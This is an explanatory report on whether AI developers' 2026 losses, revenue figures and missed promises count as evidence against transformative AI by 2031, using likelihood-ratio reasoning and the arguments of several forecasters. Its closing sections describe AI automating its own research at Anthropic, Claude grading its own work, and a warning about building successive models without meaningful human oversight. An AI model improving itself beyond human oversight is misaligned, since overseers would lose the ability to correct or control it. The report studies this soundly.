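# Whether AI companies' losses and missed promises are evidence against imminent transformative AI

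## What the question asks and how an observation counts as evidence

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $10.9 billion from its operations, according to investor documents described in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* in the Wall Street Journal. Nine days after OpenAI presented those figures, its rival Anthropic went public and ended its first trading day worth more than a trillion dollars, according to *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* (Gulf News, 2026).

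Both are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, that some leaders of such companies expect AI to match human intellect within one to four years. Language models drafted most of that review, and RAND's researchers directed and checked it. Some observers take the losses, together with products that did less than their makers promised, as a sign that such AI is not close. Others answer that companies racing to build it would lose money anyway, or that sales are a poor measure of what a model can do. The facts about the companies can't settle this until we specify what event the two sides disagree about and how far a single observation can move a reasonable estimate of its date.

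### What would have to arrive, and by when

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term "transformative AI" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and defined it twice. One definition goes by impact: transformative AI is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The other goes mostly by capability, and a system meets it in any of three ways:

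- it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives a change of that size
- it could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages
- it is itself the main driver of the change, as a very advanced surveillance or weapons technology might be

Karnofsky thought that AI with these capabilities would quite likely have the impact too, but neither definition strictly implies the other.

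Open Philanthropy later found that most newcomers misunderstood how large a change the term "transformative AI" implies, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. It charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they shifted far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. A very profitable software industry would not be a large enough change to count as transformative.

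Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The term describes only what a system can do, though many sources use it where others say "transformative AI". Karnofsky thought AGI would very likely count as transformative, but that a narrower system could too, such as one that sped up science enormously but was mediocre at everything else.

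The same future can count as transformative AI when the term is defined by capability but not when it is defined by economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists. On average, they gave a 14% chance to a world in 2030 where AI outperforms all software engineers and works at the level of a highly competent chief executive, and where robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. That world would satisfy most definitions by capability, yet the median economist expected the American economy in it to grow by about 3.5% a year, against 2.5% in the group's ordinary forecast. The United States had a decade of faster growth than that as recently as 1992–2001. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often take transformative AI to mean a tenfold acceleration of growth, which is far more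 than one extra percentage point.

Some experts also evidently think that AI could remake society without ever meeting a strict definition of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers of a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026. Under the survey's definition, an AGI system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Assuming that such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. The same experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI would have an impact at least as great as agriculture's by 2040. The comparison is inexact because one figure is a median and the other an average.

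Even within one survey, a change of wording can shift the forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a difference of 69 years. The survey is too old for either date to serve as a current forecast.

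Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It then enters widely used products, and later it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. Open Philanthropy adds that an impact can become inevitable long before anyone feels it. It says that by 1810 the industrial revolution may already have been bound to transform the world, though most of the transformation was still to come.

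This report uses "transformative AI" in its economic and social sense, and "imminent" to mean arriving by the end of 2031. The choice of sense matters because weak sales in 2026 are stronger evidence against an early impact than against an early capability. An industrial revolution visible by 2031 would need a great many customers well before then, while a system that can do the work of scientists could exist in a laboratory before its maker had sold much of anything.

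### How far one observation can move an estimate

The tool for weighing an observation is the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Write H for "transformative AI arrives by the end of 2031" and E for the observation. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H after seeing E as P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), and it gives the probability of not-H in the same form. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form:

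P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the observation doesn't change the odds, however dramatic it is.

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the size of the effect and are not estimates. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that transformative AI is near, which is odds of 0.25. Heavy losses might have a probability of 0.9 if it is near and 0.85 if it is not, since young companies in a spending race lose money either way. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.06, and multiplying the odds by it gives 0.265, or a probability of about 21%. A run of missed product promises might have a probability of 0.7 if transformative AI is near and 0.9 if it is not. That ratio is 0.78, which would lower the original odds to 0.194, or a probability of about 16%.

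| Illustrative observation | Probability if near | Probability if not near | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes | 20% would have become, had the opposite happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy losses | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 21% | 14% |
| Missed promises | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 16% | 43% |

The last column helps check whether someone's reasoning is consistent. The estimates a person might hold after an observation, weighted by how likely each seemed beforehand, must average to the estimate they started with. Someone who drops from 20% to 16% because companies missed their promises should therefore have been prepared to rise to 43% if the companies had kept them. It would be inconsistent to lower the estimate much over missed promises if kept promises would barely have raised it.

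The ratios here are also likely to be close to 1 because "not by the end of 2031" includes worlds where transformative AI arrives in 2033, as well as worlds where it never arrives. A company's 2026 accounts would look much the same whether transformative AI arrived in 2031 or 2033. For a ratio to be far from 1, an observation has to be improbable under one hypothesis and common under the other. Describing the observation precisely can help. "An AI company lost money" is likely on almost any view, but the probability of "one company lost more than its whole revenue while a close rival nearly broke even" might differ more between the two hypotheses.

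Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the observations are independent given each hypothesis. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and Jin's article both draw on one presentation to investors, so the loss they report should be counted once. Double counting is harder to spot when the observations look different. Once we know that a company is losing money, we can expect it to raise more capital, look for new sources of income such as advertising, and attract articles about a bubble under either hypothesis. The ratio for a second observation should therefore use its probability given the first, and if the second follows almost automatically from the first, that ratio is close to 1. In the illustration, someone who applied 0.78 three times to observations that all reflect the same fact would end at about 10.5%, when the evidence supports 16%.

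Optimists can make the same error when they treat large investments and company leaders' forecasts as signs of confidence in early AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing most often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other but are not independent evidence. A firm may also spend heavily without believing that AGI is near, because it fears the consequences if a competitor builds it first.

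### Indicator, input and test of trust

In October 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether the bursting of an AI bubble should change anyone's mind about near-term AGI. One of them divided the possible answers into those that treat finance as an indicator of AGI and those that treat it as an input towards it. This distinction clarifies much of the wider dispute, because the same sum of money can be evidence for near-term AGI in one role and against it in the other.

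Money is an indicator of what the technology can do. Customers pay for work that is worth more to them than it costs, so sales are some evidence of how good the work is, and investment is some evidence of what investors expect. The forum participant added that this inference has to be at least roughly symmetrical, so anyone who would move their AGI forecast later after a market collapse should also have moved it earlier during the boom.

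Money is an input that helps cause AI progress because it buys compute, the computing capacity that developers need to train and run their models. With less money, they train fewer and smaller models. An operating loss can be a discouraging indicator, since customers are not covering the company's costs, but also a sign of a strong input, since part of the spending goes into the next generation of models. That spending can continue only while somebody is willing to finance the loss. If the financing stopped, progress could slow even though nobody had learned anything new about the limits of the technology. Promises can also affect progress. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up the development they predict.

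The companies' finances and promises also bear on the date by helping to show whether the companies' statements deserve trust, a role the forum exchange did not separate out. This matters to anyone whose estimate relies on those statements. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that everything else a person knows supports 15%, and that confident statements from company leaders have raised this to 20%. If the leaders' forecasts turn out to be worthless, the estimate should return to 15%, but it should not fall further on this ground alone, because a worthless forecast is not evidence for the opposite outcome. A missed promise can lower the estimate further only as an indicator, by showing that the systems lack an ability one would expect by now if transformative AI were near. Someone who follows direct tests of AI systems may already know about that lack, and would then need to avoid counting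 it twice.

### What the accounting terms mean

Revenue is what a company earns from its customers in a period, before subtracting costs. Companies have some freedom in what they include. According to the Russian trade report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners, which offer its models on their own computing platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Their revenues are therefore not quite comparable.

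Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for AI is mostly the cost of inference. A company can have a high gross margin and still make a large loss. For example, a company with $10 billion in revenue and $4 billion in serving costs has a gross margin of 60%, but it loses $9 billion if it also spends $15 billion on research, staff and marketing.

That $9 billion is an operating loss, the amount by which all running costs, including research, exceed revenue. Companies often also publish an "adjusted" figure that leaves out costs they choose, which can turn a loss into a profit. For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million but an adjusted operating margin of 15%. OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss appears to be adjusted, because it matches the adjusted margin of minus 109% that Jin reports. Headlines that compare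 it with Anthropic's $567 million are probably comparing an adjusted loss with an unadjusted one.

Net loss is a company's loss after every accounting item, including interest, taxes and non-cash revaluations. It can swing by billions in a quarter even when the business itself hasn't changed, for example because the company has to revalue shares it owes to investors.

Annualised revenue, also called the run rate, is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, typically one month's revenue times twelve. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above what it has earned in any actual year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue times four is $40 billion, while The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI gave investors an annualised figure of $50 billion. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, in *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие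 въпреки рекордните приходи*, reports that this was about $20 billion lower than a figure investors had heard a month earlier. The run rate is the least reliable of these numbers because it depends heavily on which weeks a company scales up and which sales it includes.

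## The case that losses and missed promises count against imminent transformative AI

People who cite AI's weak finances as a reason for doubt disagree about why the finances are weak. Some blame the models, which they think can't do most paid work, and others blame firms for changing slowly. Many critics in finance ask only whether investors will get their money back. Evidence that refutes one of these arguments may not refute the others, so each needs its own premises.

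### Economic use as the test of intelligence

Yarrow Bouchard makes the broadest version of this case on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many participants expect AGI soon. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025), she wrote that generative AI makes no profit and has little practical or financial value for business customers. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), she put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. An earlier forum post, from October 2025, made the same case at greater length. Its author thought AGI within seven years was less likely than a win for Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate, had been in the 2024 American presidential election.

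Drawn together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Paid work is a better test of general intelligence than benchmarks, the standard problem sets on which developers score their models. Software has to be able to mark a benchmark automatically, and most intellectual work doesn't allow that.
2. AI does poorly on the better test. It has replaced few workers, and it has done little for the productivity of those who use it.
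3. Company leaders and famous researchers have made confident forecasts that failed, so their new forecasts deserve little weight.
4. The weakness is basic. Current models learn slowly, from enormous numbers of examples, and more computing won't change that. Some other kind of AI might learn better, but nobody knows what it is, and it would be extremely unlikely to get from first idea to AGI in seven years.
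5. Therefore AGI by the end of 2032 is extremely unlikely.

People who take early AGI seriously also worry about the gap between tests and work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Bouchard also cites Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis examined a chart by the research organisation METR that tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, and concluded that using it to predict what future AI can do is misguided. Their objection is to a measurement and doesn't depend on whether AI companies are profitable.

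Someone who accepts the first premise can dismiss a new benchmark record, but should give weight to customers starting to pay. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion. In a comment on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert 2026), Bouchard replied that such growth is compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow AI that is useful but won't lead to AGI soon. That is true, but it leaves open what level of sales would change her mind. Another commenter in the thread proposed that revenue of $1–3 trillion a year, if still growing strongly, would be fairly strong evidence for AGI or transformative AI.

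The argument is stronger if it counts only the profit that customers make by using AI and ignores what vendors earn, as one participant proposed in an April 2025 forum debate. A developer can lose money on a tool that makes its customers richer, so the developer's loss is weaker evidence of whether the tool does useful work than its customers' profit.

Bouchard thinks AI's failures are stronger evidence about when AGI will arrive than its successes. If computers couldn't play chess competently, she wrote, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI. But IBM's Deep Blue could in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no AGI. She applies the same reasoning to AI investment, and thinks a crash would be strong evidence against early AGI but a boom is only weak evidence for it.

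Reasoning of this kind can be consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of computers being bad at chess is 0.01 if AGI is near and 0.3 if it is not. Failure at chess would then cut a 20% estimate that AGI is near to under 1%, while success would raise it only to 26%. This asymmetry comes from the 0.01, which is plausible because any system close to AGI could surely play chess. It is much harder to be that sure that a company close to AGI would be profitable, since it might be spending far more than it earned on getting there.

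Readers objected most to how low Bouchard's figure was, at below 0.1%. She cites a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. One reader replied that an expert who says "unlikely" may well mean a chance above 10%. Another cautioned that people attach very different percentages to such words. In either case, the survey doesn't support a figure as low as hers.

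In the October debate, one critic agreed that language models won't scale to AGI but still thought the post's estimate was far too low. He pointed out that language models were an obscure line of research in 2018 and seven years later were passing exams that no AI could have attempted before. He argued that another approach might rise as quickly, and said he wouldn't have bothered to object to an estimate of "under 20%". The post's author answered with slower precedents, such as the four decades between backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, and the image-recognition system that made such networks popular. But the author conceded that the claim about seven years rested on intuition.

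Other commenters thought the definition of AGI was too strict. Under the October post's definition, a system must match people in reliability, adaptability, creativity and how few examples it needs to learn something. The commenters replied that a machine much faster and cheaper than a person could automate a great deal of work even if it learned less efficiently. The author partly agreed, saying that an AI that could drive, load dishwashers and work on an assembly line, but not do science, would be economically transformative without being AGI. The probability of less than 0.1% therefore doesn't apply to transformative AI.

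The conclusion about 2032 depends on the fourth premise, that nobody will fix slow learning before then. Even if poor economic performance shows exactly what Bouchard thinks it shows, it describes today's models. A company's accounts contain almost no information about whether slow learning will be fixed by 2032.

### If AI could do the work, firms would hire it

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes a narrower argument that uses revenue more directly. Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast on which he interviews AI researchers. He was responding to a common explanation for AI's modest sales, which is that any technology takes a long time to diffuse, or spread through firms and households. Patel calls this "cope", a comforting excuse. His reasoning has five steps:

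1. A firm could take on an AI as capable as a human knowledge worker more easily than it takes on a person.
2. Firms take on people all the time, so slow diffusion would not hold such an AI back for long.
3. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year between them, so firms would pay trillions for AI that could do the same work.
4. AI companies earn only a tiny fraction of that.
5. Therefore current models lack abilities that knowledge workers have.

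For the first step, Patel argues that an AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and absorb what the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring a person is a gamble because employers can't easily tell who is good, but a firm that had found one good AI worker could start more copies of it. He also quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argues that AGI could do whatever allows skilled and enterprising immigrants to join an economy immediately.

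Patel thinks AI models lack continual learning, the ability to learn on the job. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked why people are worth employing, which is that they can pick up hundreds of such tasks from a few remarks and some practice. No laboratory would find it worthwhile to build a separate training process for its own way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task.

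Patel points out that developers buy practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that these purchases would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills by themselves. He grants that teaching a common tool once, for every user, may be cheaper than having each copy learn it. But he doesn't think this approach works for company-specific knowledge, which most jobs require. This part of the case doesn't depend on revenue, so a large rise in sales wouldn't refute it.

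The essay's subtitle describes Patel as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". He expects AGI within a decade or two, and a far greater upheaval than most people imagine, because billions of copies of an AI could pool what they learn. He also expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work, so rising revenue alone would not refute his view.

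Patel also gives a reason to doubt that revenue would provide early warning of transformative AI. The best knowledge workers produce a disproportionate share of the value, so a model that matches the median worker may earn much less than its test results suggest. He thinks the effect might be explosive once models match the best people. If he is right, sales could look disappointing until models are close to that level.

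The first step is to infer missing ability from low sales, and this inference holds best for AI that resembles a whole human employee. A system that greatly sped up science but did little else could count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition, and few firms would have reason to buy it.

The missing ability doesn't itself imply a date, so Patel separately estimates that human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years. Counted from December 2025, that range begins at the end of 2030, so his estimate doesn't exclude arrival by 2031. A reader replied that AI able to automate most coding and analyse experiments could compress the remaining 5 to 15 years of research into one to three. Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in a 2026 interview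 that continual learning could arrive within one or two years, according to the summary *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He also thought it might prove unnecessary, because models generalise from broad training and can take in very long documents while they work.

### Impact waits for adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept the explanation that Patel rejects. The two computer scientists count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will matter little. They are predicting that its effects will take a long time to arrive. The argument can be set out like this:

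1. AI methods, the products built on them and the adoption of those products advance at different speeds.
2. A technology transforms an economy only after people have adopted it and reorganised their work around it.
3. That reorganisation depends on people and institutions, and a better model can't speed it up much.
4. Earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly and unevenly.
5. Therefore AI's transformative effects will take decades, even if very capable models arrive early.

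Narayanan illustrates the stages in his lecture slides. A language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is a product. Individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Adaptation comes last, when software has become so cheap to write that extreme personalisation is possible. He also notes that tests of a model don't show whether a product based on it is useful, which is close to Bouchard's complaint about benchmarks. This suggests how a company can judge its model correctly and still miss its promises. The model does well on tests, but the product or its users lag behind.

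According to a review of the essay in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, buying more Nvidia chips won't speed up the slow, messy changes that the third premise describes. The argument depends on this premise. A sufficiently capable AI might do part of its own installation, whereas electricity could not rewire a factory or train its workers. If AI could do this, the history of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to it.

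Company losses play almost no part in this argument. *AI as Normal Technology* bases its forecast that AI's impact will take decades on past technological revolutions, and Narayanan and Kapoor could make the same forecast if OpenAI and Anthropic were both highly profitable. Slow adoption and disappointing products do support this forecast, but it concerns only AI's impact, so it is compatible with a laboratory building AGI next year.

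### Two explanations for the same sales

Patel can cite the same modest sales as Narayanan and Kapoor, but disagrees with them about the cause, and therefore about what would happen if AI improved.

| Question | Patel: missing ability | Narayanan and Kapoor: slow diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why do firms buy so little AI? | Models can't learn a job as people do | Firms and institutions take a long time to change |
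| What if AI as able as a human worker appeared tomorrow? | Firms would soon spend trillions a year on it | Its transformative effects would still take decades |
| What do low sales reveal about ability? | A great deal | Very little |

Some evidence can distinguish the two explanations. If the models lack an essential ability, every firm that uses them should run into the same limit, but if organisations are the obstacle, new firms should get much more out of the same models than old ones do. George Lee of the bank Goldman Sachs reports the second pattern, with large productivity gains mostly at companies built from scratch around AI. This favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view only slightly, because a new company can also choose a business that suits what the models already do well.

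The more someone expects firms to adopt AI slowly, the less they can learn from Patel's argument. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI able to do most knowledge work already existed. Low sales would then have a probability of 0.95 if firms adopt slowly and 0.02 if they adopt quickly. If no such AI existed, low sales would be practically certain. For someone who gives slow adoption a 30% chance, the probability of low sales despite capable AI is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.30, so low sales count roughly three to one against such AI existing. For someone who gives slow adoption a 70% chance, the probability is 0.67, and low sales count only three to two against it. These ratios apply to whether such AI exists now. The ratio for whether it arrives by the end of 2031 would be closer to 1, because a missing ability might be developed in the meantime.

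The two arguments therefore don't reinforce each other, but a sceptic can legitimately combine them. If firms adopt slowly, even a breakthrough in 2027 would come too late to transform the economy by 2031. If they adopt quickly, low sales show that today's models lack something important. Imminent transformative AI then requires both that the missing ability arrives within a few years and that firms adopt it fast. This is the best argument from low sales, and it doesn't depend on who is right about the speed of adoption. Its weakness is that sales figures don't show how long the missing ability will take to find.

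### A bad investment and a distant technology

Jim Covello, the head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, is often grouped with these sceptics, but his claim is about returns. He told a Goldman podcast that a business must eventually make money and that AI has moved further from doing so over the past couple of years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’*, Fortune). He said that companies adopting AI are in many ways losing more on it than they were two years ago, and that every additional dollar of investment raises the profit needed to justify the total.

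Covello calls some current models "terrific", accepts that they have advanced rapidly and admits that consumers took to AI far more eagerly than he had expected. He says the delay in the payoff doesn't mean it will never come. He also doesn't advise investors to avoid the companies that spend the most on AI. He prefers the shares of the large cloud companies to those of the chip makers, which he says are capturing nearly all the economic value while their customers lose money.

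AI can be a bad investment and still be close to transforming the economy. Competition might push the price of very capable AI down towards the cost of running it, so that users gained a great deal while developers earned little. Patel expects competition to stay fierce because rival laboratories have so far caught up with every advance. AI could also be a good investment without being close to transformative. Under Bouchard's post, one reader suggested that the markets imply at least a 10% chance of AGI. David Mathers replied that models could justify high valuations by making most office workers much more productive, without being able to do all human labour.

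Schubert adds that claims of hype and bubbles are a stronger objection to valuations than to consumption. Investors pay for profits that may never come, while customers who use a product every day have some idea of its worth. A fall in share prices could therefore show that investors had overpaid without weakening the evidence from users.

Covello and Bouchard both look at whether businesses make or save money by using AI. Covello treats this as the deciding question, while Bouchard treats it as a test of intelligence. His argument would be about timelines only with the added claim that businesses fail to profit because the models aren't good enough. But he says that in many cases companies have put capable AI agents to work on data that isn't ready for them.

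## The case that they count for little

Many people who expect transformative AI soon think that losses, missed promises and even weak sales should barely change estimates of when it will arrive. They argue that companies would lose money whether or not transformative AI was near, and that a broken promise discredits only the person who made it. They also argue that AI could speed up its own development before any of it reaches customers, and that researchers can test what models do without looking at companies' finances.

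### Companies would lose money either way

A company whose leaders expect transformative AI within a few years has a reason to buy compute before it has the customers to pay for it, because a competitor that bought earlier might build it first. A company whose leaders wrongly expect the same thing would buy just as much. Losses therefore show what a company's leaders believe and what investors will finance, but very little about whether the leaders are right.

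Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares, shows how far this spending can run ahead of sales. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many customers have made no long-term commitment. Anthropic, however, has to pay for some infrastructure for years even if it doesn't use it. One equipment lease alone will cost about $125.2 billion over five years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, puts all its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company says it is working towards a "country of geniuses in a data center". Its commitments are reasonable if it builds one soon, but could ruin it if sales stop growing.

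Under some assumptions, heavy losses slightly raise the probability that transformative AI is near. For illustration, suppose an AI company has a 90% chance of heavy losses if its leaders expect transformative AI soon, and a 50% chance otherwise. Suppose also that leaders have a 90% chance of expecting it soon if it is near and a 70% chance if it is not, because they see some of the evidence but are prone to enthusiasm. The probability of heavy losses is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 if transformative AI is near and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, which would raise an estimate of 20% to about 22%. If leaders were equally likely to expect transformative AI soon whether or not it was near, the ratio would be exactly 1 and losses would not change the estimate.

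The failure of a single company would also be weak evidence about the technology. In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, Smith (2026) points out that Yahoo didn't dominate the internet despite an early lead, and that BlackBerry and Nokia lost the smartphone race.

This explanation fits losses of any size, so it can't account for the difference between two companies with similar expectations. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's loss exceeded its revenue, while Anthropic nearly broke even. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power fell from 251% of sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. If a company can expect transformative AI soon and still nearly cover its costs, that expectation doesn't explain all of OpenAI's loss. Lower prices or badly timed purchases might explain the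 rest, but so might weaker products, which would be some evidence about the technology. It also matters whether each model earns back what it cost to develop.

### What a broken promise takes away

If broken promises show that company leaders' forecasts are worthless, people who relied on those forecasts should return to the probability of early AGI they held before hearing them. Going lower would make sense only if leaders were more likely to predict early AGI when it is far away than when it is close. That might be true if companies made their boldest promises when the technology had stalled and they needed money, but someone would have to show that they do.

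A missed promise is more informative if the speaker had inside knowledge. The head of an AI company might watch an unreleased model improve for months and predict that it will do a researcher's job unaided within a year. If it can't by then, both the speaker and the evidence behind the prediction look less reliable. Rapid progress inside the company was the best evidence anyone had, and it turned out to mean less than it seemed to. Outsiders who rely on similar evidence should lower their estimates too, even if they never believed the speaker.

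A missed promise is evidence against imminent transformative AI only if it concerned an ability that such AI would need. A late shopping assistant is almost no evidence about whether AI can do science. The reason for the delay also matters. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. A target missed for that reason wouldn't show that the technology had fallen short.

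Insiders know things that outsiders don't. Between mid-August and late October 2026, Anthropic let the research organisation METR study its internal data and interview its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company had by then trained three powerful models that it had not released. METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, Anthropic also has a motive to overstate its progress. Fortune (2026) noted that the company published an account of AI building AI just as it prepared to go public.

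How far people should lower their estimates after a broken promise depends on how much they relied on promises. Most people can't test an unreleased model, and some may have based their estimates almost entirely on company statements. Someone who went from 5% to 40% on company leaders' word would have to drop 35 points. It would also be inconsistent to dismiss the leaders' failed forecasts as sales talk but trust their reports of what is happening inside their companies. People who expect AI to automate its own development rely on those reports.

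### Automating AI research before customers notice

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how people who expect this soon think it would go:

1. AI becomes good enough at programming and AI research to automate the work of a developer's own researchers.
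2. Within months it creates data and practice environments for training the next models. In mathematics and programming it can check which answers are right and train on those.
3. The automated researchers develop a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does.
4. Models that use this algorithm learn other kinds of work quickly, with only a little human data or real-world use.
5. Less than a year after AI began to automate its own improvement, it can transform the world.

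This process doesn't require many customers until the fourth step. The third step would also give models the ability that Patel and Bouchard think they lack today. Sales could therefore stay modest until shortly before AI became transformative, and a sceptic who watched only sales would get little warning.

Anthropic has told investors that it wants to do something like this. According to Mowshowitz, "closing the loop" is the core business plan in its October 2026 prospectus, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, includes a timeline of how the company develops its model Claude. Closing the loop is the last stage, dated "20XX?".

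Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports a new warning that the company might imminently reach the point its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic based the warning on what it expects of future models, not on current ones. It also said it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations safely without meaningful human oversight. Companies have legal reasons to list even remote risks in a prospectus, so these warnings are weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

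### How strong the loop is so far

Anthropic published one such measurement, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

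Claude did most of the grading. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, and that the industry has no standard method. A grader that was consistently too generous could still detect a change, so the rise since February is more informative than the level of 26%. But the index measures who does the work, not whether it gets done faster.

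In a report of 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

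Earlier estimates were lower. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR reached a higher figure than the Haiku card by including newer, unreleased models, so the rising estimates don't show that research sped up further within those few weeks.

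Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, conceded in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR's conclusion is more credible than a company's own claim, but the public still has to take much of it on trust.

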